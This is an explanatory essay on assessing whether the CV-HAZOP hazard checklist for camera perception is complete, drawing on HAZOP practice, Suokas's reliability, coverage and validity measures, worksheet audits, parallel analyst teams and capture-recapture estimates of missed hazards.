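# Judging whether a guideword-derived hazard list for camera perception is complete

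## What the list contains and what "complete" can mean

CV-HAZOP is a public checklist of circumstances that can degrade the output of computer vision software, which extracts information from camera images. Researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna presented it in 2015, and a longer journal version followed in 2017. Its entries include flickering lamps, objects without texture and corrupted memory in the processor. Engineers who build cameras into cars or robots can use the list to decide what to test, and can cite it in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How strongly the list supports that argument depends on what it leaves out.

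The method behind the list comes from the chemical industry. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team divides a plant into parts such as pipes and vessels and notes what the designers intend for each one, such as a flow, temperature or pressure. The team then applies short prompts, called guide words, to each intention. For "no" applied to flow, the team asks what could stop the flow (a closed valve, a failed pump), what would happen next and which safeguards would limit the damage. It asks the same questions for "more" applied to temperature. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes HAZOP as the most common method of process hazard analysis in the world, and it has an international standard, IEC 61882:2016. According to IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, written for chemical engineers, HAZOP provides a thorough analysis of failure scenarios if the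 team does it well. The guide words only ensure that the team asks the questions, and the answers depend on what its members know and can imagine.

### How the team built the list

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues chose HAZOP over two other standard methods. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to its causes. The team valued HAZOP's guide words as a source of ideas that the other methods lack. HAZOP also suits systems that analysts know little about at the outset.

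The team followed the flow of information through the vision system, because it has no pipes to follow. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air or water, strikes one or more objects in turn, and reaches the camera. The camera turns it into digital data, and an algorithm extracts a result from that data. Information can be lost at every step, and the team defined a hazard as any circumstance or relation that causes such a loss. It assigned each hazard to the place where the loss first occurs. A lamp that is too strong is therefore a light source hazard, even though its effect appears later as an overexposed image.

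In an article for the research magazine ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger name five such locations: light sources, medium, objects, observer and algorithm. The analysis itself used seven, because it treated the single object separately from relations among several objects, such as occlusion and shadowing, and split the observer into optomechanics (the lens and its mechanism) and electronics.

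Each location has parameters, the properties that describe it. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (polarisation and coherence) and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters in total. The team used 17 guide words, counting pairs such as "close / remote" as one. Seven are the standard HAZOP set: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". The other ten cover space and time, for example "spatial periodic" for a regular pattern and "faster / slower" for a wrong speed. Pairing every guide word with every parameter gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations, or cells.

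Several contributors worked through the cells in parallel, with at least three authors on each location, and then compared and merged their findings. A cell counted as meaningful if any contributor could make sense of it, and as meaningless otherwise. Zendel and colleagues put the effort at nine experts over one year. The resulting list has 947 entries, slightly more than one per cell on average, though some cells yielded several entries and others none.

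### One cell, from prompt to entry

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, in a copy that a later user annotated, has three rows, numbered 183 to 185, for the medium, its transparency and the guide word "less". All three give the meaning as the medium being "optically thicker than expected". In the first row, less light gets through, so contrast falls and the algorithm may make wrong matches. In the second, reduced contrast goes with underexposure. The third contains only a cross-reference to the light source, its intensity and the guide word "less".

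The three rows on transparency describe what a driver would call fog, but none of them uses the word. An analyst turning the generic entry into a test for a particular system has to name the specific condition, such as fog, smoke, spray or muddy water. Fog appears under another parameter of the medium, particles, where one row links particles about as large as the wavelength of light to a "fog effect". Another row, on more particles than expected, refers back to transparency. Because one kind of weather occupies several rows, anyone counting the real conditions in the list must first decide which rows belong together.

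The neighbouring cell shows the reason for using guide words. "More" transparency means air that is clearer than expected, which few engineers would think of as a danger. The worksheet records that the extra contrast could produce wrong matches and that the image may be overexposed.

The cross-reference in row 185 points to a row that doesn't exist. The annotated copy has rows for light sources that are off, too strong or of mixed strength, but none that combines the intensity of a light source with "less". The closest row is under "other than", for a scene that is too bright or too dim, so the hazard is on the list but in a different cell from the one cited.

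### Three questions under one word

A person who calls such a list complete may mean that the analysts considered every cell. The worksheet is the evidence for this claim about procedure. Reviewing it is tedious but finite, since the reviewer only has to check whether each of the 884 cells holds an entry or a note that the team tried and found nothing.

"Complete" may also mean that the model contains every relevant parameter. The grid cannot show this, because the analysts derived it from the model. If they had left particles out of the medium, they would have had 51 × 17 = 867 cells, could have considered every one, and would have produced a record as full as the real one. The actual worksheet notes that the algorithm may mistake a particle drifting close to the lens for an object in the scene. Without particles in the model, no prompt would have led them to ask about this, though they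 might have found the same problem by luck through another cell, such as the one for a single object that is closer than expected. Zendel and colleagues ask that the parameters of a location be adequate to characterise it. Counting filled cells cannot show whether they are adequate, which is a judgement about optics and software.

A safety engineer usually needs a stronger claim, that the list contains every circumstance that will degrade the system in use. (ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, calls such a circumstance a "triggering condition" when it sets off hazardous behaviour without any component having failed.) A list can fall short of this even with a full grid and a sound model. For example, a detector might report a signal ahead when the object ahead is a lorry carrying traffic lights along a motorway. The model has the right parameter, the position of an object, and the cell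 for "other than" has an entry for an object that is out of place for its surroundings, with unexpected results from the algorithm. An engineer who has heard about the lorry can easily file it there, but one who hasn't will read the entry, think of something else and order no test with a lorry.

The answer to the third question depends on how specific an entry has to be. For instance, under the algorithm's models and the guideword "part of", the worksheet lists a model that misses essential aspects or situations, resulting in missed detections. Most failures of a trained detector would match that description, so if such matches counted, a list containing only that entry could pass as complete. Zendel and colleagues suggest a better threshold when they explain that an entry for a hazard absent from the test data serves as an informal specification for a new test case. The entry about essential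 situations falls short of this threshold because, unlike an entry for optically thick air, it doesn't specify anything a test engineer could stage.

A hazard list can also be incomplete because it omits combinations of conditions. A guide word changes one parameter at a time, but a camera at dusk may face low light, wet asphalt and oncoming headlamps together. The worksheet touches on this problem in its row for light sources arranged in a regular pattern, but lists the consequences only as dependent on the combined parameters.

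The original paper does not clearly separate these meanings. Zendel and colleagues describe creating an "exhaustive" checklist in the introduction, but in the conclusion they call the list "not considered final". Both statements can be true if "exhaustive" means that the team worked through every combination its model generated, and "not considered final" means that the world may hold hazards the team did not think of. If "exhaustive" meant that no degrading circumstance was missing, the conclusion would contradict it. The team expects to update the list with lessons from evaluations, testing and systems already in operation, which makes sense only if they expect to find gaps, though they do not estimate how many. A safety case that quotes "exhaustive" should therefore also quote "not considered final".

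The paper also uses "completeness" to describe test datasets, measured by the percentage of relevant hazards on the list that the images show, such as 70 per cent. This figure is usually called dataset coverage. It takes the list as given, so a dataset with an image for every relevant entry would score 100 per cent even if hazards were missing from both the list and the images.

In the stereo vision experiment, algorithms made more errors in image areas that experts had marked as hazardous. This supports the view that the entries describe real difficulties, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because a list made up entirely of real difficulties can still omit half of them.

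### Measuring against a stand-in

Scoring a list on the third question would mean dividing the number of degrading circumstances on it by the number that exist. Nobody knows the second number, and anyone who had the full set would not need the list. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) point out in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, a study of two contractors competing for a British defence project, that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service. For a camera system, the full set also changes, because a retrained algorithm may cope with fog that the previous version could not, but have trouble in conditions that used to cause none.

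The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas worked on this problem in the 1980s, when critics faulted safety analyses for their omissions but hardly anyone had measured those omissions. His 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested two methods, HAZOP and work safety analysis. A later article, *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988), proposes three measures for general use: reliability, coverage and validity. Each uses a reference set that someone can collect in place of the unknown full set of hazards.

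To measure inter-analyst reliability, several people or teams independently analyse the same object. The reference set is everything any of them finds.

Reliability = hazards found by one analyst or team ÷ hazards found by all analysts in the study together

Suppose one team finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The pool then holds 80 hazards, so the first team found 75 per cent of the pool and the second 62.5 per cent. Adding a third team can lower these scores but never raise them, because it can only enlarge the pool. A team working alone always scores 100 per cent, so a score is meaningless without the number of teams. Hazards that every team overlooks don't affect the score. The calculation also needs each team's findings from before any discussion, but the 947 entries of CV-HAZOP are what remained after the contributors had merged theirs.

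The score also depends on what counts as one item. Suokas distinguished hazards from deviations and determining factors. Caseley and colleagues explain deviations as events that may lead to an accident, and determining factors as constant safety pitfalls. Agreement was better on hazards than on the other two, and HAZOP reliability ranged from 100 per cent down to 50. A CV-HAZOP entry such as underexposure is a possible cause of harm, so it resembles a deviation more than a hazard in Suokas's sense, and the lower end of that range is probably the fairer comparison.

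Coverage compares the hazards one method finds with a reference set. This set contains the hazards that other methods have found, limited to those the first method is supposed to look for.

Coverage = hazards in the reference set that the list contains ÷ hazards in the reference set that fall within the method's scope

The restriction is reasonable. A worn brake disc causes no loss of visual information, so its absence from CV-HAZOP is not a defect. But the restriction also lets the person scoring the list raise its coverage by ruling missed hazards out of scope. If other methods supply 50 hazards and the list contains 40 of them, coverage is 80 per cent. If the scorer then rules five of the ten missing hazards out of scope, coverage rises to 40 ÷ 45, or 89 per cent, with no change to the list. A reviewer should therefore ask who set the scope, and whether they did so before or after seeing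 which hazards the list had missed.

The denominator is also ambiguous. Caseley and colleagues write it as the total identified in the whole experiment, which a reader could take to include what the method alone found. If the list in this example has 200 entries, all within scope, that reading gives 200 ÷ 210, or 95 per cent. The two versions measure different things, so a bare percentage, such as the 89 per cent that Caseley and colleagues quote from Suokas for HAZOP, is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

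To assess validity, investigators collect accident and incident reports, extract the contributing factors as a reference set, and check how many of them the analysis had identified.

Validity = contributors to recorded incidents that the list contains ÷ all contributors to those incidents

This measure comes closest of the three to the question about the system in use, because its reference set does not depend on what analysts imagined beforehand. It does depend on what investigators wrote down, so it omits any hazard that has not yet caused an incident and any hazard that caused an incident for which they recorded a different explanation.

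The matching can also involve considerable judgement. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, gathered accounts of disturbances and accidents from Finnish process plants and decided which contributors each method would have identified if someone had applied it across the plant. They were estimating what a method could have found when they already knew what had happened. The comparison can be more direct for a published list because its entries can be read, but the lorry with its traffic lights shows how easily someone who knows about an event can match it to a broad entry.

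Timing also limits the measure. Caseley and colleagues observe that accident data often become available only towards the end of a system's life, well after people have had to decide whether to accept its safety case. The plan is to keep updating CV-HAZOP from operational experience, but once an incident has contributed an entry, it can no longer serve as an independent test of the list. A reviewer who wants a fair validity figure (71 per cent for HAZOP in Suokas's own trials) therefore has to use incidents that the compilers had not seen.

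## Auditing the worksheet: model, parameters, guide words and empty cells

A reviewer can examine the worksheet as soon as a safety case cites it, without waiting for incident data. The checks should follow the order in which the team built the grid (model, parameters, guide words, then cells), because gaps at each stage carry over to the next.

*Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) lists 17 ways a HAZOP can miss a credible scenario, most with examples from accident investigations. The US workplace safety regulator cited the chemical company Formosa Plastics for leaving out key guide words for batch processes, in which a plant makes its product in separate lots. At the sterilisation company Sterigenics, the analysts overlooked a key process variable and evaluated no scenario in which gas reached an explosive concentration.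 Both companies' worksheets could still have had every cell filled for the guide words and variables they did use.

### Does every cause have a location?

Zendel and colleagues justify their model with existing theory. They use information theory to describe a message travelling from a transmitter to a receiver and picking up noise on the way. They use sampling theory to explain the errors that arise when a sensor turns a continuous scene into discrete numbers. They take the influences on an image from the rendering equation, which graphics programmers use to compute how light reaches a virtual camera. The 2017 journal version adds control theory, which deals with systems that measure their surroundings and react to them.

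Theoretical support for the model is uneven. The team uses "information" to mean data with a meaning attached and expressly sets aside the mathematical definition, so no theorem guarantees that the chain from lamp to algorithm includes every point at which a system can lose information. The rendering equation is a good guide to lamps and surfaces, but its original form assumes that nothing between surfaces scatters light, so it doesn't cover fog and can't justify the parameters of the medium. Control theory would suggest a loop from the output back to the scene, since a car that brakes hard tips forward and changes its camera's view. None of the seven locations represents the vehicle's response.

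The 2015 paper also makes the strong assumption that all the scene data and interpretations needed to solve the task exist at the outset. Hazards are whatever is lost after that. This is a tolerable simplification for an algorithm that engineers write by hand, but a trained detector gets its interpretations from labelled examples, which can be wrong before any light enters the camera. The worksheet occasionally mentions training. In one row, a light source in an unexpected position lowers the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. But training is only part of the consequence in that row, and the model has no separate location for collecting and labelling the data.

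Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, analysed an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. Their method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning component, and the inside of the trained model. At the system level, the analysts could record misclassification as a cause of a crash, but they had no component in which to look for its origin. The life-cycle level has nodes (their term for locations) for data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings and deployment. Applying the guide word "wrong" to labelling produced an entry for people mislabelling images, with low prediction accuracy as the result and checking the labels as a remedy.

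The innermost level produced a different kind of entry. Applying "wrong" to feature extraction led the analysts to identify a learning rate so high that parts of the network stop responding, and a badly set pooling layer, which can discard important information when it condenses the image. A CV-HAZOP analyst could file both problems under the algorithm, but only if they had already thought of them.

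HILLS has gaps in areas that CV-HAZOP covers well. None of its eleven nodes represents the water, the light or the dock, so the analysts had no systematic prompts for murky water. Its stopping rule is also weak evidence that a hazard list is complete. Qi and colleagues say that analysts can skip the innermost level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels, but analysts would already need to know what all those hazards are to apply the rule.

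Engineers may also set a model's boundary for reasons that have little to do with perception. Car makers apply ordinary quality management, and no special safety analysis, to components they do not class as safety-relevant. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that such components can contribute to hazards once the system includes AI. A reviewer can check for omissions by trying to assign each item in the actual product's parts list and training pipeline to a location in the model. Any item without a location is a possible gap.

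### Are there enough parameters?

In the journal version, the CV-HAZOP team warns that a location with too few parameters is insufficiently modelled and its analysis will probably contain gaps, while too many parameters add effort and redundancy. The team therefore had a reason unrelated to completeness to stop adding parameters.

A reviewer can check a location's parameters against a physical description written by someone else for another purpose. Physicists describe four processes that affect light crossing a medium: absorption, scattering out of the beam, scattering into the beam, and emission. In CV-HAZOP, transparency covers the dimming and particles cover the scattering, but none of the medium's five parameters covers emission. Burning gas emits light, so the reviewer would look for flames elsewhere in the worksheet. An analyst could treat them as a light source, so the missing parameter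 does no harm in this case.

Parameters can also be too broad. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the position of a light source has 43 rows, while the number of light sources and their area have 16 each. Position has so many because it combines distance, direction and movement. As separate parameters, these would give 51 cells instead of 17, and some of the new cells would prompt new ideas. For example, the worksheet has no row for "reverse" applied to position, which is hard to interpret. Applied to direction alone, "reverse" suggests light from below, such as low sun reflected off a wet road. Software that infers shape from shading can then mistake a bump for a hollow. The existing row for a light source in an unexpected position covers this case in principle, but would not lead a test engineer to stage it.

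### Are the guide words the right ones?

Zendel and colleagues wanted enough guide words for a broad view but avoided redundant ones, because every additional word adds 52 cells. Molloy and McDermid (2022) chose a different set in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*. They apply guide words to the output of perception, such as the positions and types of objects that a car's software reports. They began with eleven standard words and dropped "before" and "after", because they were interested in which objects the software reports, not the order in which it identifies them. They also added "intermittent".

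| Guide word | Example of a cause in CV-HAZOP | Meaning for a perception output |
|---|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light | The software misses a relevant object |
| More | The light has a higher average frequency than expected | It reports several objects too many |
| As well as | Two lamps shine on the same object | It reports an object that is not there |
| Part of | One object hides part of another | It misses an object that is there |
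| Reverse | A light source casts a shadow | It reports a pedestrian moving away who is approaching |
| Other than | A lamp projects a different pattern | It puts an object in the wrong class |
| Early / late | The camera's iris opens too early | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Temporal aperiodic | A lamp fails at random moments | No equivalent |
| Intermittent | No equivalent | An object appears in some images and not in others, or changes class |

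Molloy and McDermid concede that "intermittent" could be a special case of "no", because an object that comes and goes is sometimes missing. They added the word because of malfunctions they knew of, such as the repeated reclassification of a pedestrian before a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona. A separate word is useful even if "no" covers the same deviations, because guide words serve in practice as reminders, and an analyst who reads "no" will probably picture an object that the software never detects.

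CV-HAZOP's guide words for periodic and aperiodic change work well for intermittent failures such as a flickering lamp. But a detector's output can also change from one frame to the next while the scene hardly changes. An analyst will find no reason to consider this in the cells for the light, the medium or the lens, and could find one only in the cells for the algorithm.

The number of guide words is a poor measure of breadth because their meanings can overlap. In the scheme for perception outputs, "no" and "part of" both describe a missed object, while "more" and "as well as" both describe a false detection. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and suggest that with experience they might be able to reduce these words to false positives and false negatives.

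Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, notes that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it. Qi and colleagues also call the selection quite subjective. For machine learning they added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for interference by an attacker). CV-HAZOP has no word for deliberate interference, such as a vandal's sticker on a road sign.

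To repeat the step that produced the guide word "intermittent", a reviewer can collect known malfunctions of similar systems, hide the worksheet's entries, and ask which guide word and parameter would have led an analyst to each malfunction. If several malfunctions fit a cell only after a long explanation, the set of guide words probably needs another word.

### Can a fresh analyst fill the empty cells?

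A cell may be empty because the combination makes no sense, because the analysts considered it but thought of no hazard, or because nobody considered it. Only a full record shows which. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that only a minority made an entry for every guide word, including those that revealed no hazard. Others recorded only the hazards, or only the points that required action. The researchers concluded that incomplete records substantially undermine any attempt at quality assurance, but they also warned that there is no simple link between how much a team writes down and how well it works.

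The public CV-HAZOP worksheet is incomplete. Five of its first 131 rows contain the word "MISSING" in place of a meaning. The parameter for the number of light sources has rows for ten of the 17 guide words, but no entry or note for the other seven.

In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) reports 1,470 entries in the full online checklist, compared with 947 in the original paper. Cross-references, "MISSING" rows and later additions could account for the difference. A reviewer should check which of these explain it before calculating a percentage from either number.

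A fresh attempt at two of the "MISSING" cells produces one hazard that is already on the list and one that is new. For the position of light sources and "spatial periodic", the obvious meaning is a row of evenly spaced street lamps. The list already has this under the number of light sources, so filling the cell would correct the worksheet without adding a hazard. For the spectrum of a light source and "slower", an analyst might think of a metal-halide floodlight, which takes minutes to reach its final colour after someone switches it on. This would be a new entry, because the neighbouring rows describe only colours that change periodically or unpredictably.

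The number of cells that look meaningless depends heavily on the analyst. Guiochet describes three robot projects in which different analysts applied the same guide-word tables to models of similar size. The analysts found a meaning for 179 of 297 deviations (60 per cent), 134 of 317 (42 per cent) and 65 of 324 (20 per cent) when they applied the guide words to the conditions for each robot task. The robots differed, so the analysts do not explain the whole spread, but the projects with the highest and lowest shares both involved mobile robot arms working alongside people in factories.

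Those two projects also show that filling more of the grid does not necessarily yield more hazards. Counting both task conditions and the messages between person and robot, the analyst who filled the larger share of cells interpreted 768 deviations and found 21 hazards, while the other interpreted 152 and found 28. Many cells lead to the same hazard, and some are empty only because the model omits a detail. For example, one project's diagrams did not specify how often the robot should send any message, so "less than", which covers messages sent too rarely, produced nothing.

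A reviewer can put a number on wrongly emptied cells by sampling. Suppose that 300 of the 884 cells have no entry, and a fresh analyst attempts 60 of them, drawn at random. If she finds no credible hazard in any of them, the largest share *p* of wrongly emptied cells that fits this result at 95 per cent confidence is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 4.9 per cent, or about 15 of the 300 cells. If she finds a credible hazard in three of the 60, the best estimate is 5 per cent (15 cells) and the upper bound rises to 12.4 per cent (37 cells). Both bounds are slightly too high, because the sample takes in a fifth of all the empty cells.

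The calculation assumes that the analyst recognises every cell that deserves an entry. To test this, the reviewer can mix in 40 filled cells with their entries hidden. If she fills only 20 of these, she recognises about half of the cells that deserve an entry, and the bound of 37 cells doubles to about 75, a quarter of all the empty cells. Even this bound is probably too low, because the original team missed the wrongly emptied cells, which suggests they are harder to recognise than the 40 control cells.

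The three finds also need sorting into missing hazards and duplicates of entries elsewhere in the list. If two are duplicates, the upper bound for cells with a missing hazard is 7.7 per cent, which is 23 cells, or 46 after the same correction. These are counts of cells, and one cell can hold several hazards.

A purely random sample can miss errors that occur in blocks, so the reviewer should draw a separate sample from each block. If a general reason for leaving cells empty is wrong, it may have emptied dozens of them at once. For example, Zendel and colleagues explain some sparse areas of the grid by saying that words about time do not fit the medium or the lens mechanism very well. Yet their own example for "early / late" is an iris, which is part of the lens mechanism, opening too early. A fog bank that thickens faster than expected also combines the medium with a word about time.

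### Pairs of hazards and slow changes

Even with every cell correctly filled, the grid would still treat deviations mostly one at a time. Covering pairs would mean working through 383,214 double cells, because the 52 parameters form 1,326 pairs and each pair allows 17 × 17 = 289 combinations of guide words. The original team needed a year for 884 cells, so at the same pace it would need more than 430 years for the pairs.

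Analysts can still look for pairs of entries that affect the same quantity. In low light, a camera may keep its shutter open for longer, which increases the blur of moving objects. A detector might cope with a dark street or a fast cyclist separately, but fail on a fast cyclist in a dark street. Listing the quantities that several entries affect, such as exposure time or contrast, would give a reviewer a manageable set of pairs to check. Molloy and McDermid leave for further study the related problem of common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several functions together.

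The effect of a deviation can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. In Molloy and McDermid's example, cruise control underestimates the relative speed of the car ahead. The effects differ depending on whether the car is pulling away from a standstill or holding its speed, so they propose an additional column for operating modes. HAZOP studies of process plants have the same difficulty with start-up and shutdown, and Rushton and colleagues judged that some companies' procedures did not deal with them adequately.

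CV-HAZOP's guide words for time mostly concern short events, such as a mistimed flash or a flickering lamp. They are less likely to make an analyst think of a lens cover that turns hazy over five years, or of a software update. Molloy and McDermid observe that an over-the-air update can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, and Wu and Lind call a hazard evaluation a "snapshot in time". The safety case should therefore state which software version the analysts assumed and who decides whether the cells for the algorithm must be reviewed again when a new version is released.

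### Deriving the classes from physics

Japanese car makers try to avoid this dependence on prompts and imagination. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association describes a method that derives test scenarios from physical principles, which it presents as an alternative to driving very long distances and to collecting and sorting recorded traffic data. The association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework*, now at Ver4.0 (2026), had a separate evaluation method for perception disturbances by Ver3.0. The idea is that roads present an endless variety of scenes, but a sensor can respond to them in only a few physical ways. If analysts divide those ways into classes that cover all of them, every disturbance must belong to one of the classes.

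For a camera, an argument for completeness might be that a pixel's recorded value depends on four things: the light from the object, the light from elsewhere, the exposure time, and the conversion of light into a number. If the value is wrong, at least one of these must have differed from what the designers expected. This argument is stronger than any available for CV-HAZOP's 17 guide words, because a critic has to find an error in the physics and cannot simply propose another word.

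But the argument only shows that the classes are exhaustive. "Light from elsewhere" includes a projector that casts an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and an analyst can overlook it as easily as the lorry with its traffic lights. The physical principles also cover only what happens up to the sensor. In an example that Molloy and McDermid reproduce, a Tesla's software mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, although the pixels may well have been accurate. No comparably short list of principles describes how a trained network can misread a correct image.

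A full grid shows that the team has at least considered the cell to which each hazard belongs, provided that the seven locations include every cause, the 52 parameters every property and the 17 guide words every kind of deviation, and that hazards act one at a time. Checking a sample of empty cells can put a bound on how often the team wrongly left a cell blank. No sample of cells can test the assumptions above, because every cell comes from the same model, parameters and guide words. Testing them requires analysts who did not start from the same grid.

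## Using independent analysts and estimating what they all missed

At least three authors worked on each location of CV-HAZOP in parallel, which improved the list. If three analysts each independently recognise 60 per cent of the hazards, each misses 40 per cent, but together they miss only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent.

The 60 per cent is invented, and a reader cannot replace it with a real figure from the published accounts. Neither Zendel and colleagues, in their description of the analysis, nor Zendel, in his dissertation, reports how many hazards each contributor found or how many several contributors found separately. According to the dissertation, the participants discussed their results to improve consistency and remove duplicates. Duplicates are hazards that two people found independently, so removing them without publishing a count left no public record of how far the analysts agreed.

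Even with overlap figures, the grid itself would have remained untested, because every contributor worked from it.

### Keeping the teams apart

A reviewer can still commission new analyses. Repeating the whole study would be expensive, but repeating it for a single location is affordable, such as the medium, which has 5 × 17 = 85 cells, about a tenth of the grid. The algorithm would be a sensible second choice, because experts on fog may know little about trained networks, and a good result for one location is weak evidence about the other.

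The teams should differ in background. One might consist of optical engineers and another of people who investigate field failures. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, suggest that commissioning several risk assessments from practitioners with varied expertise might be a cost-effective way to gain safety knowledge. At least one team should work without the CV-HAZOP grid, and preferably without having read the list, since otherwise nobody would be able to notice a missing parameter.

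All teams need the same description of the system and its operating conditions, and the same rule for how specific an entry must be. Without that rule, one team may write "reduced visibility" where another lists twelve kinds of weather. The teams work without sharing drafts, and each hands in a dated list that nobody edits afterwards. The lists are matched, discussed and merged later, and the reviewer keeps the raw lists alongside the merged one. Recording each team's hours also helps, because a team that found fewer hazards may have had less time.

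If the teams' shared instructions mention low sun as an example, low sun will probably appear on every list, and the teams will seem to agree more than they do. The reviewer should leave any hazard named in the instructions out of the count.

### How far parallel teams agree

In Suokas's experiments, inter-analyst reliability for hazards (the share of the pooled hazards that one analyst or team found) reached 100 per cent for HAZOP in only one of three studies. Experience was a poor predictor of performance, and in one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another case, the analysis missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards of one subsystem. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search being "heuristic" rather than "algorithmic". Two competent teams can therefore both follow the method correctly and produce different lists.

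A company that runs the same process at several sites provides a natural version of this experiment. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared the HAZOPs from different sites for two such processes. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the plants, since Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that "identical" plants are rarely exactly alike.

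Their result gives a rough idea of what a single team misses. Suppose there are three sites, and each has the same independent chance *p* of recognising any hazard. Equal numbers of one-site and all-site hazards require

3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³

which gives *p* = 63 per cent. One site would then miss more than a third of the hazards, and all three together would miss about 5 per cent. The 5 per cent holds only if every hazard is equally easy to find.

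Teams also disagree about the hazards they do find. In the European ASSURANCE project, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility, and Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report that the ranking of hazardous scenarios could depend on whether a team took a probabilistic or a deterministic approach. Rae and colleagues reviewed such exercises and found that teams with the same source data gave probabilities for the same event that differed by as much as a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues conclude that poor agreement is evidence against a method's accuracy, but good agreement cannot confirm it because teams can make the same mistake. Although these disagreements are about numbers, the conclusion also applies to hazard lists.

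### Two contractors and one requirement

The most useful comparison for a reviewer comes from a British Ministry of Defence competition in which two contractors developed rival designs for equipment on a land vehicle and each kept its own hazard log. Caseley and colleagues report that independent safety auditors compared the two logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

Both teams used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects, and an assessor judged their principal engineers to be of a similar standard. The teams spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification. Differences in time spent or competence therefore explain little of the disagreement between their lists.

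Before counting anything, the auditors had to decide which entries described the same hazard. The comparisons fell into four classes.

| Class | Relation between the entries | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a function | The same function inadvertently activated |
| 2 | Same meaning, after some judgement | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
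| 3 | One entry corresponds to several, or several to several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic manuals | Human error |
| 4 | No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | Inadequate ventilation |

The two entries in the last row are separate examples of a hazard that one contractor listed and the other did not. Even the match in class 2 is debatable. Contractor 1's entry is about harm to the operator's hearing, but a high noise level could also reveal a friendly position to an enemy, which is a different hazard with a different remedy.

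The auditors had the most trouble with Class 3, which would be common when comparing visual hazard lists. If one team writes "medium optically thicker than expected" and another writes "fog", "smoke" and "spray", a matcher could count one shared hazard, or one shared hazard and two that the first team missed. A workable rule is to credit the first team with smoke only if it wrote smoke down, as an example or in the consequences. The matcher has to adopt the rule before seeing which choice makes the overlap look better.

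The counts changed considerably between the two audits.

| | Mid-point | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Reliability of Contractor 1 | 80% | 87% |
| Reliability of Contractor 2 | 59% | 89% |

At the mid-point, 34 of the 56 hazards were on only one list. Some of these applied to only one of the two designs. Others were possible omissions, and the ministry passed some of them to the winning contractor, so the comparison had a practical benefit even without statistics.

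The contractors sometimes agreed that a hazard existed but disagreed about its severity. Of the 35 hazards they shared at the end, they gave 23 the same severity. Their ratings differed by one degree on seven and by two on three. For the remaining two, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Most of the larger differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

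### Estimating the total from the overlap

Reliability doesn't account for hazards that both teams missed. Caseley and colleagues estimated how many there were with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. A biologist catches some fish, tags and releases them, and later makes a second catch. If half of the second catch is tagged, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

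For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the tagged fish. Let *N* be the unknown total, *N*₁ and *N*₂ the numbers that the two teams find, and *N*₁₂ the number they have in common. The second team finds a fraction *N*₂/*N* of all hazards. If the teams are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same fraction of the hazards on the first team's list, which is *N*₁₂/*N*₁. Setting the two fractions equal gives

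*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

At the mid-point, this gives 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, of which the contractors had found 56. At the end, it gives 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, of which they had found 46. The estimated number of hazards that both had missed therefore fell from 11.5 to 0.9.

The number missed also has a formula of its own, which makes it easier to see where the estimate comes from:

Missed by both = (found only by team 1) × (found only by team 2) / (found by both)

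For the mid-point, this is 23 × 11 / 22 = 11.5. If either team finds no hazards that the other missed, the estimate is zero, however careless that team was. Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20 of the same 30. The first team may have found every hazard, or the second may have found only the obvious ones, but the formula gives zero in both cases.

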